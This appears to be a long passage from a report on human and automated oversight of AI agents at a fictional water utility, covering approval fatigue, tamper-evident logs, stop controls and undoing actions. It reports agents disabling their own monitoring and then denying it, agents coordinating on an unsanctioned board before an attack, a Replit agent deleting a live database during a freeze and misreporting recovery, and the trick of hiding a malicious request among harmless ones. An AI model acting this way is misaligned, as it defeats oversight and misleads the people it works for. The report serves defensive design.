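A 60% catch rate may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That alone doesn't show that users miss dangerous requests, because most of the requests were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. So the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

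Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Eastmere's supervisors would presumably take more care, since their mistakes could affect a town's water. But if they caught only 13.6% of errors in the example above, they would miss about two per shift.

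Inattentive approval has also caused damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Medicine has studied this problem for longer, under the name automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced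 radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Expertise therefore gives only limited protection.

Drug alerts provide evidence from everyday work. Like approval requests, they interrupt a busy person, although here the software is questioning the doctor's decision rather than the doctor reviewing the software's. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. Many such overrides are probably right. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 alerts clinically relevant, though the study deliberately covered drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors who get used to dismissing alerts may then dismiss one that matters.

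*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per consultation. They were also less likely to accept reminders if more of them were repeats. The total number of patients they saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study is observational, but it suggests that Eastmere should worry more about repeated requests and requests that arrive together than about shift length. If nine works need the same order on the same morning, the supervisor should see one request with nine lines.

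### Whether to keep approving individual actions

Several AI companies now argue that people cannot approve every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. All three companies have an interest in this argument because they sell agents, and approvals slow agents down. But the arithmetic supports it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that approvers may lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work long before a failure reveals the loss.

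Requiring too many approvals might even make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. With the fixed number set at 50, 39% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, but only 22% did when 72% of all actions were sent. This result follows from the assumption about fatigue, which Turan did not test on people. Ancker and colleagues' finding about total workload suggests that real fatigue may be less simple. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. Limiting how many requests an agent may send per hour would help, but Kodathala and colleagues found no such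 limit within a run in any of the seven systems they could test for it.

Yet the evidence against approval comes mostly from people who had to answer dozens of similar requests about routine commands. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the whole plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may just disagree with plans more often, but the gap suggests that many people do think about a request when the decision is important. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Approval also makes a particular person responsible before the harm occurs. When the harm would be permanent, even a modest chance of catching the error justifies a few minutes' delay.

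Eastmere should therefore keep individual approval for the few actions that could interrupt the water supply or hurt someone, and look for ways to ask less often about the rest. For example, the maintenance manager can approve a week's schedule of pump services at once. The schedule has to list each pump and date, because a vaguer description could cover almost anything, and anything not on it needs a new request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, similarly suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start.

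A long run of approvals does not prove that the agent is reliable. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

### Planting errors to test the approvers

Eastmere can measure how often its supervisors catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did. About once a shift, the head of compliance's team inserts a false request into the supervisor's queue, such as an order for five drums. The gateway never sends a planted order, even if the supervisor approves it, and the screen shows that it was a test right after the supervisor decides. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. If they miss an error, Eastmere should first check whether the screen or the workload caused the miss.

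Suppose the supervisors catch 45 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 78% to 97%, so they may be missing more than one error in five. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to about 87% to 92%, but planting 500 errors would take more than five months, even with three shifts a day. Eastmere also can't learn much from 50 tests about whether one supervisor does worse than another, or whether everyone does worse at 5 a.m.

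The interval accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the measured rate will be too high. Testing also changes what supervisors expect. With 24 requests per shift and a 1% error rate, a real error appears about once every four shifts, so adding one planted error per shift makes errors about five times as common. That probably keeps supervisors more alert, which is useful, but the measured rate then holds only while the tests continue.

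Eastmere should also count how many good orders its supervisors refuse. A supervisor who refuses every order will catch every planted error, but the works will eventually run out of chlorine. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the screen with the fewest unsafe approvals also had the most refusals of safe requests.

### Samples and second approvers

Someone can check a random sample of the 216 actions that no longer go to an approver. Checking 20 per shift would take another 80 minutes. If 1% of actions are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including an error, so sampling is more useful for measuring the error rate than for catching individual mistakes. If 300 checks over 15 shifts find no errors, Eastmere can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

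A second approver could help more. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they catch 84%. But this doubles the work, and it's doubtful that the two would be independent. Both see the same screen, and if it leaves out the container size, both will probably miss the error. The second approver may also trust the first, while the first takes less care because someone else will check. Eastmere should use two approvers only for its most serious requests, and hide each person's answer from the other until both have decided.

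### Approval by other agents

Agents can approve each other's actions without getting tired. The agencies suggest this for moderate stakes but would add a person for high stakes. Agents built on the same model share its mistakes, and according to recent research, agents may also leave problems to one another.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was about 59 percentage points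 lower than with the single agents' software. With two less capable models, the gap was about one point for one and five points for the other.

The researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete software less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but they accounted for less of it in a second task, building a news recommender.

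Peer review did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

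The study undermines the assumption that more agents make an approval safer. It doesn't prove that the agencies' suggestion would fail, because voting on a chemical order is much simpler than building software with conflicting goals. A single automated checker with a clear job looks more promising. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where people stopped 13.6%. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, language models caught 98% of attacks when they saw the trusted screen but only 30% when they relied on the agent's description. With the trusted screen, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials.

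Eastmere should therefore use one checking agent instead of a committee, and run it on a different developer's model. The checking agent compares the order with the supplier's catalogue and a written list of faults, and never sees the order agent's explanation. It may refuse an order or add a warning to the supervisor's screen, but it can't approve anything that needs a person's approval.

Some evidence suggests that such warnings help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others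 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But a mistaken green light could make people careless, so Eastmere shows its supervisors the checker's warnings and does not tell them when the checker finds nothing.

### The AI Act's article on human oversight

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of the high-risk systems on the infrastructure list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them during use can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires the operator to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If Eastmere's Irish twin let an agent control its water pressure, the supervisor would need a working stop control and the authority to use it.

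The article does not require a person to approve every action. It sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people must have "separately verified and confirmed" such an identification before anyone acts on it, according to the wording reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. A second person who merely countersigns the first one's decision would not seem to satisfy this requirement.

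The Act also does not specify how to prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. An attendance list from training on this bias would not show whether supervisors had become better at refusing bad orders. The results of planted-error tests would be much better evidence for a regulator, especially if the operator also reported how many good orders its supervisors refused.

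## Keeping records that can reconstruct what happened

A supervisor's approval can prevent harm only at the moment of decision. If a regulator or an insurer asks about that decision months later, the supervisor may have forgotten it, and Eastmere has to rely on its records.

Suppose that by June 2027 Eastmere has raised pump settings to step 3, which lets its agent change a pump's speed once a person approves. At 23:04 one Monday the agent slows a duty pump for the night. At 23:20 a resident phones to report a burst main. A sudden change in pump speed can burst a main, so an investigator has to find out what the agent did and whether that caused the burst.

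### Seven questions and one log entry

The log entry has to contain the information an investigator needs to answer seven questions. Eastmere's entry for the pump combines records from several systems.

| Question | Entry for Monday 14 June 2027 | Source of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent and version acted? | Pump agent 2; model version 4.1.7; standing instructions version 12; tools version 3 | Agent registry; vendor's service |
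| For whom? | Network controller, staff number 214; job 0614-93 | Login system |
| Under which permission? | "Changing a pump setting", step 3, valid to 30 September; rule 8, version 5: the standby must be ready and a person must approve | Policy decision point |
| On what information? | Outlet pressure 4.1 bar at 23:01; standby pump ready at 23:00; links to saved copies | Pressure gauge; maintenance system |
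| Who approved it? | Shift manager, staff number 087, at 23:04:31: from 1,450 to 1,200 revolutions per minute, over 60 seconds; saved copy of the screen | Gateway |
| What changed? | From 1,450 to 1,200 revolutions per minute, in 4 seconds, starting at 23:04:33; outlet pressure then 3.5 bar | Pump controller; pressure gauge |
| What was refused? | The same change at 22:41, because the maintenance system still listed the standby as out of service | Policy decision point |

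The manager approved a change spread over 60 seconds, but the pump made it in four. The investigator should therefore examine the pump controller and any recent update to its software before blaming the agent or the manager.

It is easy to leave out the permission as it stood at 23:04, but the log needs it because the network manager may since have changed the rule. Goli (2026), an engineer at the bank Capital One, similarly argues in the opinion piece *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that a policy of narrow permissions does not prove that an agent had narrow permissions on the day of an incident. Goli would have the policy layer, rather than the model, record each decision, along with the policy version and inputs used.

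The information field has to preserve what the agent saw, because sensor readings and web pages change. Goli would record where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, and whether it influenced a decision or entered the agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep between jobs. A wrong container size in that memory could spoil an order weeks later, and an investigator who looked only at records from the day of the order would not find the cause.

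Records of refused requests matter because they show what happened before the permitted action. At Eastmere, the controller checked that the standby pump's service had finished, updated the maintenance system and asked again at 23:00. Without records of the refusal and the update, the investigator could not distinguish these events from an agent making repeated requests until one was allowed.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the pump controller recorded only a "remote command", the investigator would not know whether the agent, an engineer or a timer had sent it.

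The log should also record some things that fail to happen. *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on AI logs from the standards body CEN, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. At Eastmere, this would include a tank falling to 3,000 litres with no order placed within a day. The agent cannot log an order it missed, so the stock system has to make that entry.

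### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The pump agent's own log would show a command to slow the pump over 60 seconds, but only the controller measured what the pump did. Even the controller may record a command as complete when a worn part has kept the pump from responding, so the entry also includes a reading from a separate gauge.

An agent's explanation of its reasons is less reliable than the record of its commands. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that developers typically train these models to produce answers like those people rate highly, which is different from training them to recognise the limits of their knowledge. If asked why it ordered five units of hypochlorite, Eastmere's purchasing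 agent might reply that it had checked the catalogue and found five units sufficient, even if the gateway's log showed that it had never opened the current catalogue and had only copied the last order.

An agent's account of what it did can also be false. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the system that monitored it and then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

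Tools that examine a model's internal workings may provide better explanations, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for operational technology. For now, Eastmere keeps the agent's stated reasons, marks them as the agent's own statement, and uses them to decide where to look first. If the agent claims to have read a catalogue page, the investigator can check whether it requested that page, though a request doesn't prove that the page influenced the order.

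The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Eastmere makes this comparison every night. An action that appears only in the agent's log may have failed, or the agent may have invented it. An action that appears only in the pump controller's log is more worrying, because either the agent left something out or somebody else used its key. If both logs contain the action but the details differ, as they do for the 60 seconds, an engineer investigates the next morning.

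The comparison works only if the clocks agree. If the pump controller's clock were five minutes slow, its record would show the change at 22:59, before anyone had approved it. Eastmere therefore sets all the clocks from one source and logs any correction.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Somebody may want to alter the log after an accident. It could be an intruder, an employee who made a mistake, or an agent following an instruction to tidy up old files. Eastmere makes alterations detectable in four steps:

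1. **Collect.** A separate program, the collector, receives records from the agent, the gateway, the policy decision point and the equipment. It numbers each one and adds it to the end of the log. The senders cannot change a record afterwards.
2. **Chain.** The collector copies the hash of the previous entry into each new one, and then calculates the new entry's own hash. (A hash is the short fingerprint that Eastmere's gateway also uses to compare an order with its approval.)
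3. **Copy.** Every minute the collector sends the new entries and their hashes to a second store. Neither the agent nor the staff who administer it can write to this store.
4. **Hold deletions.** A request to delete any part of the log waits until the head of compliance has reviewed it.

The agencies' guidance supports the third and fourth steps. It recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them.

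If H is the hash function, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and on the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Three entries from the night of the burst main might look like this, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,101 | Shift manager approves 1,200 revolutions per minute, over 60 seconds | 7c1e | a94f |
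| 5,102 | Duty pump slows to 1,200 revolutions per minute in 4 seconds | a94f | 03bd |
| 5,103 | Outlet pressure is 3.5 bar | 03bd | d617 |

Suppose a technician who installed the update that made the controller ignore the 60 seconds now changes "4 seconds" to "60 seconds" in entry 5,102. The hash of that entry becomes, say, 88e2. Entry 5,103 still contains the old hash, 03bd, so a program that checks the chain finds the mismatch.

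A technician who controls the whole log could also quickly recalculate the hash of every later entry, making the chain consistent again. But the second store still holds the old hashes, so the two copies would disagree from entry 5,102 onwards. The second store also reveals when someone has deleted the newest entries, which would leave the rest of the chain consistent. An intruder could still change or delete entries undetected in the minute before they are copied, so Eastmere copies entries about pump settings and chlorine doses immediately.

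All this shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the collector received them, not that they were correct to begin with. If the pressure gauge was faulty and the real pressure was 2.5 bar, the log will still contain the wrong figure. The chain also would not expose the fraud in the agencies' procurement example, because nobody altered those entries.

The chain also can't show that a record never reached the collector. Eastmere therefore has each system number its records, so that a missing record leaves a gap, and send a short message every minute even when it has nothing to report. Eastmere also compares the log with outsiders' records. If a supplier's invoice has no matching order in the log, either the invoice is wrong or the log is incomplete.

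### Following a job from one agent to another

If Eastmere's order agent, coordinator and reader kept separate logs, an investigator would find an order for five drums in one, a decision to buy five units in another and a catalogue page in the third, with nothing to connect them. The single log the agencies recommend helps only if its entries are linked.

The gateway gives each job a number at the start, and every agent and tool working on the job has to include that number in its records. Each record also identifies the one that led to it, so an investigator can work backwards from the order to the coordinator's decision and the page that led to it. Agents cannot choose the job number, because an agent that could start a new job at any time could break the trail.

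The links are just as useful for tracing a cause to its effects. Once Eastmere knows that the catalogue page caused the mistake, it can search for every job that has used the page since the supplier changed it, and so find the other works that may run short of chlorine.

Job numbers cover only the channels that Eastmere set up. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, roughly 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Goli takes these figures from an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. A log of approved messages between agents would have missed the board, so an operator also needs records of its network traffic. Goli also describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent misbehaved. The institute's monitoring detected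 unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

### Volume, retention and privacy

Suppose Eastmere's agents take 20,000 actions a day, counting every sensor reading and catalogue search, and each entry takes up 50 kilobytes:

20,000 × 50 kilobytes = 1,000,000 kilobytes = 1 gigabyte a day

Six months of entries would take up about 180 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, and six years would take up only about 2.2 terabytes.

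Finding anything in the log is harder. Fifty kilobytes of plain text is about 8,000 words, so the agents could produce about 160 million words a day. The agencies warn that much of what agents log is repetitive or irrelevant to oversight. Eastmere keeps the seven answers in fixed fields that a program can search, and stores the agent's longer reasoning separately. Staff read only the entries that trigger an alert and a random sample of the rest.

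Saved copies of the data an agent relied on can take up much more space than the log entries. If 1,000 actions a day relied on a 2-megabyte catalogue, saving it each time would add 2 gigabytes a day. Eastmere saves each version once and records the version's hash in each entry instead of a copy. An investigator can use the hash to find the right version and confirm that nobody has altered it.

Log entries should last at least as long as harm might take to be discovered. Eastmere services its pumps once a year, so damage from a bad setting in July might not be found until the following June, when a log kept for six months would be gone. CEN's draft standard applies the same reasoning to irreversible harm, requiring logs to last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. Eastmere keeps all entries for 13 months. It extends this to six years, the usual time limit for contract claims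 in England, for entries about actions that score 3 or 4. Rules on medicines and flights can require different periods.

The best reason to delete the rest is privacy. The log holds the staff numbers of the people who approved each request, suppliers' emails and whatever customer data the agents have read. If an agent reads the list of customers on home dialysis and the log includes a copy, more people may be able to see that medical information. Eastmere logs a reference to the customer's record instead. Its head of compliance holds the list that matches staff numbers to names, and the company logs every search of the log.

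Removing a name from an old entry in the hash chain would change that entry's hash, so Eastmere stores personal data outside the chain, together with a long random number. The entry in the chain contains only a hash of the two combined. When the time comes to delete the data, Eastmere also deletes the random number, and the chain remains intact. The random number is necessary because someone could otherwise hash every customer's name until one matched.

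Supervisors also have an interest in privacy, because the same log records how quickly each of them approves requests and how many planted errors they miss. If managers use these figures to rank staff, supervisors may start refusing good orders to protect their scores. Eastmere should tell supervisors in advance who can see the figures and for what purpose.

### What the EU AI Act requires

From December 2027, high-risk systems on the EU's infrastructure list must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying when a system may present a risk or may have changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the operator monitor it in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those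 logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same requirement for operators. It also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

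Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If the vendor stores all the logs on its own computers, Eastmere's Irish twin might comply with Article 26 without holding any, and would depend on its contract for access to them. The logging and retention articles also don't mention hash chains or copies in separate storage.

According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending regulation that postponed these duties also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system that only assists users or optimises performance no longer automatically counts as one if its failure would not create a risk to health or safety. Even if the logging duty doesn't cover Eastmere's purchasing agent, the utility needs a log, because nobody could trace the order for five drums without one.

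### Technical standards for AI logs

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details that the EU AI Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two forthcoming standards fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of logging. CEN's draft European standard builds on it and connects it to the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

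Neither was final in June 2026, when Smith wrote. The international standard had reached its final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, about six months before the duties apply, which leaves vendors little time to redesign their logs. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards that receive a favourable response at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, which may save some time. CEN would then leave the comments for the next version, so the first may have known weaknesses.

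The drafts give a fair idea of what to expect. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells advice on compliance, covers an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, systems would log events during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. For each error, the log would record its severity, any retries, the fallback used and how staff learned of it. An operator would also need rules on who may read, write or delete logs. The draft sets no fixed format, so two vendors could both comply and still produce logs that Eastmere cannot easily combine.

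CEN's draft covers less than Eastmere's investigator needs to know. It defines traceability under the Act as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The slowed pump incident might pass that test, since the right version of the agent was doing its intended job, but the investigator would still not know who approved the change or why it took four seconds. Eastmere should treat the standards as a minimum and use its own seven questions to decide what else to log.

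### A timed reconstruction drill

A policy on logs doesn't show that anyone can use them, and the best way to find out is to try retrieving them. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

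Once a month, Eastmere's head of compliance picks one of the agents' actions from the past year. She or he picks it from the records of the pump controllers or the purchasing system, because picking from the log would never reveal an action missing from it. Two employees who don't work with the agents then have two hours to answer the seven questions without asking the agents or the project team. Some drills take place at night, when the people who know the system best are asleep. At the Irish twin, answering within two hours would leave most of a day to prepare the 24-hour warning that NIS2 requires.

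Eastmere counts the drill as failed if any of these happens:

- A question has no answer, or the only evidence for the answer is the agent's own statement.
- The two hours run out.
- The hashes don't match and the records don't explain why.
- The employees need the project team or the vendor to find or read a record.
- They cannot list the other actions that relied on the same information.

In the first drill, employees might find the pump, the approval and the sensor readings within 20 minutes, but find the model's version recorded only as "latest", the vendor's label for whichever model it is currently running. The drill would then fail because nobody could establish which model acted in January. Eastmere can't repair the old entries, but it can insist that the vendor report the exact version from now on.

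Twelve drills a year are too few to measure how complete the log is. If one action in ten could not be reconstructed, 12 drills on randomly chosen actions would still have a 28% chance of missing the problem, so a year without failures is only modest evidence that the log is complete. The drills are more useful for finding faults that affect every entry, like the word "latest", and for giving staff practice before a real incident.

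An investigator may also want to replay a decision by giving the same model the same information, but the model may respond differently. CISA and its partners explain that engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that differences in the surrounding text or in live data can change an agent's action even when the request looks identical. The vendor may also have retired the model. An investigator therefore can't conclude from a different answer that the log is wrong, or from the same answer that the agent had the same reasons the first time.

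Replaying a decision many times is more informative than replaying it once. Suppose Eastmere runs the hypochlorite decision 100 times from the saved information, in a test system that cannot place real orders. If the agent chooses five units in 30 of the runs, the mistake is not rare, and its true rate is probably between about 21% and 40%. If the agent never chooses five units, either the mistake is rare, with a rate probably below 3%, or the log is missing something that influenced the agent.

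The policy decision point, by contrast, is conventional software that applies fixed rules. Given the saved request, the same version of the rule and the same readings, it should reach the same decision every time. Eastmere replays that decision in every drill and counts any different result as a failure.

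## Stopping the agent, undoing its actions and working without it

A shift manager who sees an agent making mistakes has to limit the damage within minutes. That takes three separate abilities: stopping new actions, cancelling actions under way, and repairing the effects of completed ones.

Suppose Eastmere's supplier replaces its usual hypochlorite with a weaker one under the same product code. The agent's orders are for the right volume at a normal price, so they pass every check and the buyers approve them. On Wednesday a treatment supervisor notices the lower strength on a delivery note, and the shift manager stops the agent. This prevents an order that the agent was still preparing for one works. The supplier has accepted an order for a second works but not loaded it, so somebody has to phone and cancel. At a third works the weak hypochlorite is already in the tank and can't be separated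 from the old stock, so the treatment team measures the mixture's strength and raises the dosing rate to match.

Even a stop button may not prevent every new action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used frameworks for building agents, using small programs and no language model. In every framework, under at least one set-up, an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five that can hold an action for approval, another action running in parallel could go ahead during the wait. The tests show that these failures are possible but do not measure how often they happen. In more realistic tasks, models made their changes one at a time, so the approval problem did not arise on its own.

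### Why revoking a credential may not stop the work

The obvious way to stop an agent is to revoke its credential, but Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect depends on how far the work has progressed. Revocation can block the agent's next request. A request that another service has already accepted will still go ahead unless that service cancels it.

Suppose Eastmere's maintenance agent schedules a job for 2 a.m. on Sunday and passes part of the work to a sub-agent. On Saturday the duty manager revokes the agent's key. If the scheduler runs jobs under its own login and the sub-agent has its own credential, the job will still run and the sub-agent will keep working. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs that an agent has been stopped can be misleading.

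| What staff see | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The agent software confirms the cancellation | It received the request | Work it has already passed on |
| The agent's program has ended | That program is no longer running | Sub-agents, queued jobs and timers |
| The registry lists the credential as revoked | Services that check the registry will refuse it | Other credentials derived from it, and requests already accepted |

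Their remedy has four steps:

1. **Retire the authority.** A central record gives each grant of authority a version number. To stop a job, the operator moves the number from, say, 7 to 8. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under version 7.
2. **Block it where actions happen.** Each system that carries out actions sets up a barrier. It then refuses every request that depends on version 7, including those that an agent scheduled days earlier.
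3. **Account for what got in first.** Each system lists the requests it accepted before its barrier was in place. The operator also has to match up messages between systems, because two systems can both truthfully report that they have nothing pending while a message is travelling from one to the other.
4. **Reach a verdict.** The job counts as stopped only if the evidence is complete. If something can still act, the verdict is "not quiescent". If evidence is missing, it is "indeterminate", however long the operator has waited.

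A sub-agent may also be working for someone else whose authority is still valid. It can continue that work only after the system has switched the work to that person's authority and checked that this authority is sufficient by itself.

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on local software. In the most informative ones, a worker program had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. The action still went through after a cancellation alone, and after the controller retired the authority without setting up a barrier. When the controller retired the authority and set up a barrier, the barrier refused the action. It also held after a restart, and against a program that had started before the authority was retired.

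The actions in these tests were test records and no outside service took part, so the tests show that the design can work, but not that a supplier's website would support it. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the systems involved, and it doesn't undo any actions. If an outside system has no way to list, refuse or confirm pending work, the verdict has to stay indeterminate, because a system with one delayed action looks the same as a system with none.

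Eastmere can put barriers in its gateway and pump controllers, but probably not in its supplier's ordering system, so after a stop a buyer has to phone the supplier and go through the open orders. Eastmere can make this easier by keeping all scheduled agent jobs in the gateway, where one barrier covers them, and by not letting agents set timers in other systems.

### How many actions get through

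While staff are noticing a problem and stopping the agent, it keeps acting. A simple formula estimates the exposure:

actions at risk = action rate × (detection time + stopping time)

For an agent that takes ten actions a minute, with six minutes to notice and 35 seconds to stop:

10 × (6 + 35/60) ≈ 66 actions

Thirty-five seconds is a realistic stopping time for a well-built system. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts the output of models across the company's research work within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That time starts at the decision, not at the alert, so detection time in the formula must include the time people take to decide. A stop can also fail. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem in a training run within 15 minutes, but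 the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. At ten actions a minute, an agent would take 1,650 actions in those 165 minutes.

In the first example, an instant stop would prevent only about six of the 66 actions, while halving the detection time would prevent 30. Limiting the agent to two actions a minute reduces the total to 13, even if nobody notices the problem sooner. The gateway has to enforce this limit, which should apply to changes but not to reading data, so the agent can still work at a useful speed.

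A rate limit does little to reduce the number of wrong actions when the agent works slowly. If Eastmere's agent places nine hypochlorite orders a week and a mistake takes three days to notice, about four orders are at risk, and only earlier detection would reduce that number. The formula also leaves out jobs that were already in a queue when the trouble began, and it counts actions rather than harm, although sixty-six wrong meter-reading reminders matter much less than one wrong pump setting.

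### Which actions people can undo

An exact reversal restores the earlier state. It requires a record of that state, and it works only if nobody has acted on the mistake in the meantime. Compensation is a new action that makes up for some of the harm, such as placing an urgent order after one that was too small. Some harm can't be reversed or compensated for. Which of these applies often depends on how soon someone notices the mistake.

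| Mistake | If staff notice early | If staff notice late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong draft work order | Delete it: exact reversal | A technician has done a needless job: pay for the time |
| Chemical order too small | Correct it before it goes out: exact reversal | Place an urgent order at extra cost: compensation |
| Wrong chlorine dose | Hold and treat the water in the works' own tank: compensation | Customers have drunk the water: no repair |
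| Email that lists dialysis customers | Delete it before it leaves: exact reversal | The recipient has read it: no repair |

Eastmere should score reversibility on the assumption that staff will notice problems late. Where the last column lists no repair, only controls applied before the action can help.

Jobs with several steps need a repair for each step, usually in reverse order. Database researchers have called this a saga since the 1980s. Suppose the agent books a contractor, warns customers about low pressure and then takes a standby pump out of service. To cancel the job, staff put the pump back, tell customers that the pressure will be normal, and cancel the contractor, who may charge a fee. This order ensures that the pump is ready before customers are told the pressure will be normal. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as a separate job that needs its own authorisation. At Eastmere,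 a person should make them, because the agent has just lost its authority and may still be relying on the wrong information that caused the mistake.

Staff have to know whether the original action went through before they repair anything. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking a grant blocks a second attempt but does not show whether the service completed the first. A buyer who phones in a replacement order should therefore quote the original order's reference number so the supplier can spot a duplicate.

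### The Replit database

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. Despite a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the app's live database of executive contacts. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work.

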